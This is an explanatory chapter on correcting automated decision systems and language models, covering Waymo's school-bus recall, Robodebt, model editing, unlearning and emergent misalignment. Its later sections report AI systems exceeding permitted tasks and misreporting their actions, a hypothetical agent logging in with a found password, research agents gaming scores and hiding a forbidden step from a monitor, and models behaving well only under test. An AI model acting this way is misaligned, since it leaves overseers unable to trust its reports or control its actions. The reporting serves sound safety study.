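A lender can run a test like Green's on its own complaints process. It could plant 80 false entries in practice files, each with a complaint and a bank statement, and split them equally between two groups of officers. The first group would see the score before checking the disputed entry, and the second would see it afterwards. If the first group finds 20 of its 40 errors and the second finds 35, the lender should hide the score until the officer has checked the record.

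## Correcting a system already in use

A loan officer who reverses one refusal leaves the software that produced it unchanged. If that software stores some missed payments twice, it will go on refusing other people who deserve a loan until somebody corrects the system itself. That takes six steps, and each can fail:

1. **Notice the error.** Few refused applicants ever see their record, so few complain.
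2. **Find its cause.** The lender might blame the credit bureau when its own import program made the duplicates.
3. **Change the system.** A programmer makes the software merge entries with the same date and amount, but may overlook duplicates whose dates differ by a day.
4. **Check that nothing else broke.** Someone who missed equal payments to two banks on the same day may now have only one on record.
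5. **Deliver the change everywhere.** One branch may still be running last month's version.
6. **Undo past harm.** The lender has to rerun old applications and contact everyone it should have approved, some of whom will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

If each step had an independent 90% chance of success, the whole correction would succeed only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

### Six remedies, from shallow to deep

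Blocking an output leaves the model alone, while withdrawing the system removes the model altogether. The other remedies fall in between.

| Remedy | At the lender | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an output | Stop automatic refusals of anyone with two or more missed payments | Little programming, but officers must decide these cases | The cause remains, and correct refusals stop too |
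| Move a threshold | Approve people from 50 points instead of 60 | One number, and probably more bad loans | It affects everyone near the threshold, whether or not their score is wrong |
| Change a rule | Merge duplicate entries | Someone has to find the faulty rule | The new rule clashes with another one |
| Retrain | Correct the table of past borrowers and train again | Data, computing and testing | The new model makes new mistakes |
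| Roll back | Reinstall last month's version | Every improvement since then | Old faults return |
| Withdraw | Let loan officers decide every application | The speed and savings of automation | The officers make mistakes of their own |

Lowering the threshold would approve the applicant who scored 50 points because of a false entry. It would also approve everyone whose 50 points are accurate, and it wouldn't help someone with a false entry and 45 points. Changing a rule is more precise, particularly in a readable model, where it may only require redrawing one curve, as with the asthma graph.

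A rollback fixes a fault only if an earlier version didn't have it. OpenAI had such a version of GPT-4o and could restore it in about a day. If the lender's software has stored duplicates since it was first installed, the lender has no fault-free version to restore.

### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, found that Google Photos, which sorts photographs by what they show, had labelled pictures of him and a friend "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label.

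Wired magazine tested the app in January 2018 with about 40,000 images, many of animals. The app found pandas and poodles, but searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. Google confirmed that it had blocked the words. When The New York Times ran a similar test in 2023, the app still found no gorillas, and neither did Apple's photo app.

The block was reasonable as an emergency measure. It prevents the app from repeating this particular insult and inconveniences only people searching for their zoo pictures. A missing label also does far less harm than a racist one.

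But blocking a word doesn't change whatever made the model confuse people with apes. Former Google employees told The New York Times that the training data had contained too few photographs of Black people. If so, the model may have made other mistakes about Black people that no list of banned words would prevent. The block also makes the fault harder to notice, because users can't tell from an empty search result whether the model has improved. A lender could similarly hide a fault by deleting "nationality" from the reasons it can list in its letters while its model still uses nationality.

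### New errors in place of old ones

Retraining can remove the cause of an error, which blocking leaves in place, but it also changes other decisions. Suppose the lender's model gets 10 of 100 applicants wrong, and a retrained version gets 8 of the same 100 wrong. If 5 of those 8 errors are new, retraining has corrected 7 of the old errors and left 3, but it has also led to wrong decisions about 5 applicants whom the original model got right.

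Each of the five is a *negative flip*, a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The number of negative flips can't be worked out from the error rates alone. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example of two updates that change overall accuracy by the same amount, although one causes negative flips in 1 case out of 10 and the other in 3 out of 10.

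Researchers calculate the rate in two ways. Five flips are 5% of all 100 applicants, or 5.6% of the 90 whom the old version judged correctly. For comparison, if the two versions' errors were unrelated, 8% of those 90 people, or about 7, would flip by chance.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in image classifiers that had to learn new categories. In one comparison on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the error rate on the original categories fell from 25.6% with the old model to 22.3% with the new one. Yet 6.1% of the pictures went from right to wrong, which means that about 9.4% went the other way.

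Language models have the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of fairly small open models. On one programming test, the old versions each solved 43 to 125 tasks, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those, or at least 8% in every case.

One example is an arithmetic problem about the weekly earnings of a teacher who gives 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. The old model correctly answered $7,425. The new model answered $2,925, the earnings from 13 classes instead of 33, so it had apparently counted only one weekday.

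#### Keeping what already worked

Many methods for reducing negative flips penalise the new model during training for departing from the old model's correct answers. In simplified form, a program looks for the model that minimises

errors on past cases + λ × distance from the old model's output where the old model was right

A larger λ protects more of the old decisions but makes it harder to learn anything new. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the developer first sets a maximum rate of negative flips and then looks for the best model within that limit.

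When a classifier that recognizes cats is trained to recognize lynxes as well, some cat pictures end up close to the boundary between the two. Ricci and colleagues therefore add a few points to the score of every new category during training. The model has to learn to score "cat" high enough to beat "lynx" despite the extra points, so cats have a safer lead once the researchers remove them. Because this alone would make the model bad at recognizing lynxes, it also learns from the correct answers of a second model trained in the ordinary way.

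In the main ImageNet comparison, this reduced negative flips from 9.2% of pictures to 6.1%, while the overall error rate barely changed (from 32.9% to 32.8%). On a smaller collection, CIFAR100, flips fell from 14.0% to 9.3%. About two-thirds of the flips remained in both cases. These methods also depend on correct labels. If the lender's table marks people who repaid late as defaulters, refusing them will count as correct, and the update will tend to preserve those refusals.

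Another approach is to keep the old model and send it the cases that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that identify such cases. The new model's confidence was the best sign on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. On harder maths and code, measuring how far the update had changed the probabilities the model gives to its words helped more often. No sign was best for every task or update, so a developer would have to retest them each time.

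A lender that makes yes-or-no decisions can run both versions and have a loan officer review the applicants for whom the results differ. In the example above, there are 12 such applicants, the 7 who gain and the 5 who lose. If the officer gets 9 of them right, the lender makes 3 errors there plus the 3 that both versions share, for a total of 6, which is 2 fewer than with the new version alone.

### Waymo and the school buses

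In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. In September 2025, cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, started driving on too early after stopping for these buses. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator.

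The cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An update that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, and moved. If Waymo is right that this never happened before the update, the fault was itself a negative flip.

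Waymo's engineers found the cause of the fault in October, and the company installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Installing it was easy because Waymo owns every car. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

By then the Austin school district had counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it would comply (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced a formal recall in early December, but said its corrections were sufficient and it would not suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). It was more cautious in a 2026 recall over construction zones, when it told NHTSA that it had restricted freeway driving until a remedy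 was ready.

The violations continued, and the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Comparing that count with one person's driving record would be unfair, because Waymo's software drives a whole fleet and meets far more school buses. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo claims "material improvement" in its performance.

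One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, says that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The November correction may have worked as intended here, but the system includes the remote workers, and new software in the cars couldn't correct a worker's wrong answer.

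In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, a period that includes the summer holidays.

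Most of the incidents could have come after the correction even if it made them less frequent. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the filing, reports that the regulator has kept the total confidential. Suppose there were 12 incidents in the two months before the correction and 18 in the ten months after it. Most would have come afterwards, although the monthly rate had fallen from 6 to 1.8. The Austin incidents show that the correction didn't end the violations. To find out how much it reduced them, the regulator would have to compare the percentage of encounters with stopped buses in which the cars drove past, before and after the correction.

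### Robodebt

Waymo's engineers had to work out why their cars didn't stop. The Australian government could easily tell how Robodebt reached its results, because the benefits program simply averaged people's yearly income over 26 fortnights.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The program spread the yearly total of A$26,000 evenly, as A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), the person would appear to have been overpaid A$450 a fortnight (0.5 × A$900). Over the 13 fortnights on benefits, that adds up to a false debt of A$5,850. People who disputed such a debt had to produce payslips that were often several years old.

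The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that social security law did not allow debts based on averaged income. The government started the scheme anyway in 2015 and automated it further in 2016. By early 2017, newspapers and campaigners were explaining the fault to the public.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefits appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and it kept using the method. An appeal could have led to a ruling that bound it in every case, but tribunal decisions at this level were unpublished and affected only the person who had complained. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton took her debt to the Federal Court, and the government reduced it to zero before a judge could rule. Individual decisions could therefore be corrected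 repeatedly without any change to the system.

The government gave up the method in November 2019, when it conceded in another case, brought by Deanna Amato, that her debt was unlawful. In May 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million. A year later the Federal Court approved a class action settlement and estimated that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from some 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million.

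The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, or less than A$300 for each person who had paid. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had shown how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Commission calculated that the scheme, which was meant to save money, had made a net loss of about A$565 million. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Repayment cannot undo all of the harm. Two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after being pursued for debts gave evidence to the Commission.

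Because the rule was explainable, campaigners could show that it was wrong, and lawyers could challenge it without examining any software. But officials who understood the fault still had the power to keep the program running. A court could take that power away once somebody brought a case that the government didn't settle first. For a fault like this one, a duty to suspend the method after an adverse ruling would have helped more than a better explanation.

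### Shelving a model before release

A system is easiest to withdraw before anyone depends on it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and that the original report did not name them.

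Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also improved on "model laziness", where a model makes too little effort once a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against unauthorised behaviour. The lender would face a similar choice with an agent that collects applicants' documents. If a payslip is missing, one agent might abandon the file, while a more persistent one might log in to the employer's website with a password it found in an email. The second would complete more applications, so a lender that measured only completions would choose it.

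OpenAI did not have to notify users or repair harm to them, because it had never released the model to the public. It also decided for itself what to test and what result was good enough, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. Robodebt's operators had similar freedom and used it to keep the scheme running.

According to Mint, OpenAI is working on safety and alignment before it releases this model or later ones. Meanwhile, its users have the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks through other organisations' software.

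## Changing what a language model says or does

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. Holmen has never been accused of a crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons, and came close to their age difference.

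On 20 March 2025, the Vienna privacy organisation noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on Holmen's behalf. The complaint is based on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires companies to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate personal data without delay (noyb, 2025). The organisation asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and to *fine-tune* the model (train it further on a small set of examples) until it gives accurate answers about Holmen. It also asks for temporary limits on the use of his data and suggests a fine.

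If the lender's records contained a false statement about someone, a clerk could correct one field. A language model has no such field.

### What OpenAI can do for Holmen

OpenAI had already faced a similar demand over a public figure's date of birth. It replied that factual accuracy in these models "remains an area of active research", according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024). noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said it could only block the data on certain prompts.

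BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that OpenAI responded to the Holmen case by saying the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company has since updated its models. ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks who a person is, and noyb agrees that it has stopped calling Holmen a murderer. Reporters at The Decoder could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. They add that without seeing the whole chat, nobody can rule out that Holmen's earlier messages influenced the answer.

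Web search works outside the model, so the parameters that produced the murder story may be unchanged, and the model could still give a false answer to a question that doesn't trigger a search.

The French data protection authority, CNIL, describes two other remedies, retraining and output filters, in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026). It considers retraining the most effective and accepts filters when retraining would be disproportionate. A filter on Holmen's name would also block true answers about him, and would miss a question that described him without naming him. CNIL prefers that filters follow general rules against producing personal data rather than a list of names, partly because a list can let people work out who has objected.

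Whether a company must retrain depends on the harm to the person and the cost to the company. CNIL gives false accusations of crime as an example of harm. If a public figure asks to be removed from a large model, CNIL says the company may in principle refuse to retrain it. A company that retrains periodically can handle many requests at once and use filters in the meantime.

According to noyb, only retraining the entire model could make Holmen sure that the false story is gone. Even that is doubtful, because the complaint doesn't point to any text that accuses Holmen of murder. There may be nothing to remove from the training data, and a retrained model could make up a different story. CNIL acknowledges that a model may produce a false statement about a person from correlations it learned from other data, without having memorised anything about them.

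Regulators have also disagreed about whether the right to rectification applies to the model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model contains no personal data, so people can demand corrections to what a chatbot writes but not to the model behind it. CNIL applies the right to any model from which someone can extract personal data, and says this is generally possible with large language models trained on public sources.

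The Holmen case could help settle this, but it has moved slowly. The Irish authority had taken the lead by June 2025, and noyb still listed the complaint as pending in November 2026. Meanwhile, OpenAI promises in its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) to consider correction requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

### Why a fact has no single entry

During training, each piece of text slightly changes many parameters, and each parameter helps produce answers on many subjects. CNIL describes the contribution of each piece of data as diffuse.

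A language model can also store what looks like one fact as several separate associations, unlike a table of parents and children, where a single row would give either name from the other. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time.

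The lender might have this problem with a chatbot that answers customers' questions. Suppose the chatbot's model learned from old web pages that applicants need 55 points, but the threshold is 60. The false number could influence its answers to "How many points do I need?", "I have 57 points, will I get the loan?" and "Is this lender stricter than its competitors?". Correcting the first answer may not correct the others.

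### Rewriting one fact

*Model editing* means directly changing a trained model's parameters to alter one fact or behaviour. One of the best-known methods is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

The researchers first looked for the part of the network that retrieves a fact. They disturbed the model's representation of a subject, such as the Space Needle, until the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored one internal state at a time from an undisturbed run. The answer often came back when they restored a state in the middle layers at the last word of the subject's name.

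Part of each layer is a table of numbers, W, that turns one list of numbers into another. ROME treats this table as a store. The list that goes in is a *key*, k, which represents the subject, and the list that comes out is a *value*, which carries what the model associates with that subject. The edit replaces W with

W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here v is the new value, which a program finds by adjusting the layer's output until the model writes the desired answer. Wk is the layer's current value, so v − Wk is the change needed. C summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, C⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying the new table by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the old key now produces the new value.

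In a tiny version, each key has two numbers and each value has one. W is (3, 1) and the key for the lender's threshold is (1, 1), so the layer produces 3 + 1 = 4. Suppose the chatbot will write "60" if the layer produces 6. In ordinary text, the first number in a key is typically twice the second, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k is (0.25, 1), its product with k is 1.25, and Λ is (6 − 4) ÷ 1.25 = 1.6. The edit adds 1.6 × (0.25, 1) = (0.4, 1.6) to W.

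| Edit | New W | Output for the threshold, key (1, 1) | Output for a common key, (1, 0) | Output for a rare key, (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Same formula without C | (4, 2) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| ROME | (3.4, 2.6) | 6 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Change that fully protects the common key | (3, 3) | 6 | 3 | 3 |

All three edits correct the threshold. Using C makes ROME disturb common subjects less but rare ones more. The last row is based on AlphaEdit, a 2025 method that allows only changes with almost no effect on a set of protected keys.

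The idea of a store is a useful approximation, but finding where a model retrieves a fact has proved a poor guide to where to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) reported in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the restoring experiments did not usefully indicate which layer to edit.

ROME also needs a new answer to replace the old one, such as 60 in place of 55. Holmen's case has no obvious replacement, because the true answer to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" is that he isn't known for anything. An edit would have to teach the model to say that it doesn't know.

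### Where edits fail

Editing one fact in a language model often fails to update other facts that follow from it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested this with about 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. For instance, a model edited to say that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also change its answer about who Jack's siblings are. The editing methods did not change such related facts consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best results.

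The lender can therefore put "Applicants need 60 points" in the chatbot's standing instructions, or have the software look up the threshold in a database. Neither method removes the old number from the model, but a clerk can correct the instruction or the database entry in a minute.

Early tests of editing also made it look far more reliable than it was. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected 19,249 ordinary questions with known answers. For each of three language models, they took the questions it had got wrong, edited the model on one question at a time, and scored the results in two ways. The figures below are for Llama-2-7b-chat, one of the three models.

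| Method | Success in the older kind of test | Success in the realistic test | Realistic test, reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 61.1% | 56.0% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 41.1% |
| WISE, which adds a memory module | 99.8% | 21.6% | 12.2% |
| GRACE, which adds a memory module | 98.3% | 1.2% | 8.7% |

Six methods had an average success rate of 38.5% on this model, where earlier work had led people to expect about 96%.

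Much of the difference comes from *teacher forcing*, in which the older test supplies the correct preceding words as the edited model writes each word of its answer, even if the model got one of them wrong. Suppose a model gets each word of a four-word answer right 90% of the time when it sees the correct words before it. The older test would score it at 90%, but the model would write the whole answer correctly on its own only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

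The older test also cuts the model's answer off at the length of the correct one. A model asked whom the photographer Grete Stern married would pass if it wrote "Horacio Coppola", even if it then contradicted itself. This explains most of the drop for WISE and GRACE, whose edited models often added false information after the right answer.

Editing works even less well when a model is edited repeatedly. When Yang and colleagues made edits one after another in the same model, as a company handling complaints would, the average success rate fell to about 10% by 1,000 edits, which would be very few for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. They also cite studies in which editing seriously damaged a model's performance on other tasks.

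European regulators had not adopted editing as a solution by 2026. CNIL's January guidance does not list it among the main techniques, although CNIL calls research on tracing and removing data promising. Europe's data protection authorities wrote in joint draft guidelines on web scraping, published in July, that personal data still "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training (EDPB, 2026).

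### Making a model forget

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The sure way is to delete the data and retrain the model from the beginning, but that can be extremely expensive.

A developer who plans ahead can reduce the retraining needed to remove data from a model. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed splitting the training data into parts and training a separate model on each. The lender could divide 10,000 past borrowers into ten groups and decide each application by a vote of the ten models. To remove one borrower's data, the lender would retrain only the model for that group, on 999 rows instead of 9,999. But each model learns from less data, which would probably be a serious disadvantage for a language model because it needs enormous amounts of text.

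Most methods for language models therefore only approximate the result. In a simple version, a program looks for parameters that minimise

error on text to keep − λ × error on text to forget

The minus sign rewards the model for predicting the unwanted text badly. If λ is too large, the model may start writing nonsense about everything else too.

To test unlearning properly, researchers need to know how the model would behave if it had never been trained on the data. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. They trained one model on all the authors and another on only some of them, then tried to make the first model forget the authors left out of the second model's training. A successful method would make the two models hard to tell apart without harming the first model's other knowledge. None of the methods they tried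 did this.

A model that no longer answers questions about a subject may still contain the information. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and briefly retrained them on some of those facts. None of the facts could be worked out from the others, so if the information had been removed, this retraining should not have restored the rest. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the remaining facts.

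Other researchers have found the same pattern with different methods, which suggests that unlearning often trains a model not to retrieve information instead of erasing it. This matters even if nobody tries to undo the unlearning, because companies keep training their models after release, and a routine update could bring back information they had told a complainant was gone.

One promising fix is to train a new network to imitate the answers of the model that has unlearned. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that the removed information was much harder to restore in the new network, presumably because it had copied the behaviour without the information still hidden in the original. This takes less computing than retraining from scratch, but far more than editing the original model.

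### Retraining a behaviour

Many complaints about language models concern a tendency and not a fact. Suppose a customer with 50 points insists that this is enough for a loan, and the lender's chatbot agrees in order to please. The developer can fine-tune the model on conversations in which it politely sticks to 60. Alternatively, people or another model can rate its answers, and a program changes the parameters to maximise

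average rating − β × distance from the original model

The model hardly changes if β is large, but if β is small, it may learn to contradict every customer, including the one whose record wrongly shows a second missed payment. The developer has to test the new version both on customers who are wrong and on customers who are right. As with any retraining, some answers that used to be correct will also become wrong (negative flips).

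Fine-tuning can also have side effects far outside the task a model is trained on. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security holes that the user hadn't asked for and the answers didn't mention. They report that the resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, giving malicious advice and saying that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did.

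The researchers then trained another model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that users said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become generally malicious, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. The first model probably learned to act like someone who would secretly harm a user, and carried that behavior over to other subjects.

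Correcting a model by fine-tuning it on a narrow set of examples carries a similar risk, since the model may learn more from them than the developer intended. But behaviour that spreads easily may also be easy to correct. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked inside models that had picked up bad behaviour this way and found a pattern, associated with morally dubious characters, that strongly influenced it. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

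### Letting AI systems look for the correction

Finding a training method that corrects one behaviour without spoiling others takes many attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this work to agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten common failures, including flattery, deception, invented claims and revealing private information, and a small open model for each. Five agents then worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

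1. The agent reads earlier research and the other agents' results, and chooses a method.
2. It writes a description of the method before seeing any result. A monitor, which is also an AI model, compares the description with the code and rejects forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
3. The agent trains the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
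4. A separate program scores the result on three to five tests of the failure.

The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. The program multiplies the shares from all the tests and takes the root, so shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 give a total of 0, although their ordinary average is 0.5. An agent therefore can't succeed by improving on the easy tests alone. A method is also disqualified if it makes the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

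For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further study worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the bad behaviour in almost all longer conversations in which another program tried to provoke it. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the improvements did not carry over to other tests, so the variety of tests seems to be essential.

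Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human one on the seven failures that these ideas covered, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

The paper acknowledges that the comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods. If the methods were all equally good and each score had a random error of typically 2 percentage points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. The agents' cost advantage is clearer, at roughly $4 an hour for an agent compared with $150 for a researcher.

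In an early trial on a much larger model, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the unfinished version came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures. The researchers measured nothing else, so the trial doesn't show that the two were equally safe in other respects.

The researchers detected cheating by agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. This rate is low, but it counts only the cheating they caught. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, some built training data that imitated the tests, and some hid a forbidden step from the monitor.

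The main limit is that these failures were already "well-characterized". The agents had good tests because other people had defined the failures and worked out how to measure them. No such test would have existed for the effect of insecure code on conversations about other subjects before somebody noticed it. All these corrections also require that the system not work against them, for example by behaving well only when it recognises a test.

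*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that in research where success is a matter of judgment and mistakes are hard to spot, automated researchers could produce a convincing case that a new system is safe, with a serious error that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if no agent tried to deceive anyone. Developers would then release the system with more confidence than if nobody had studied it.
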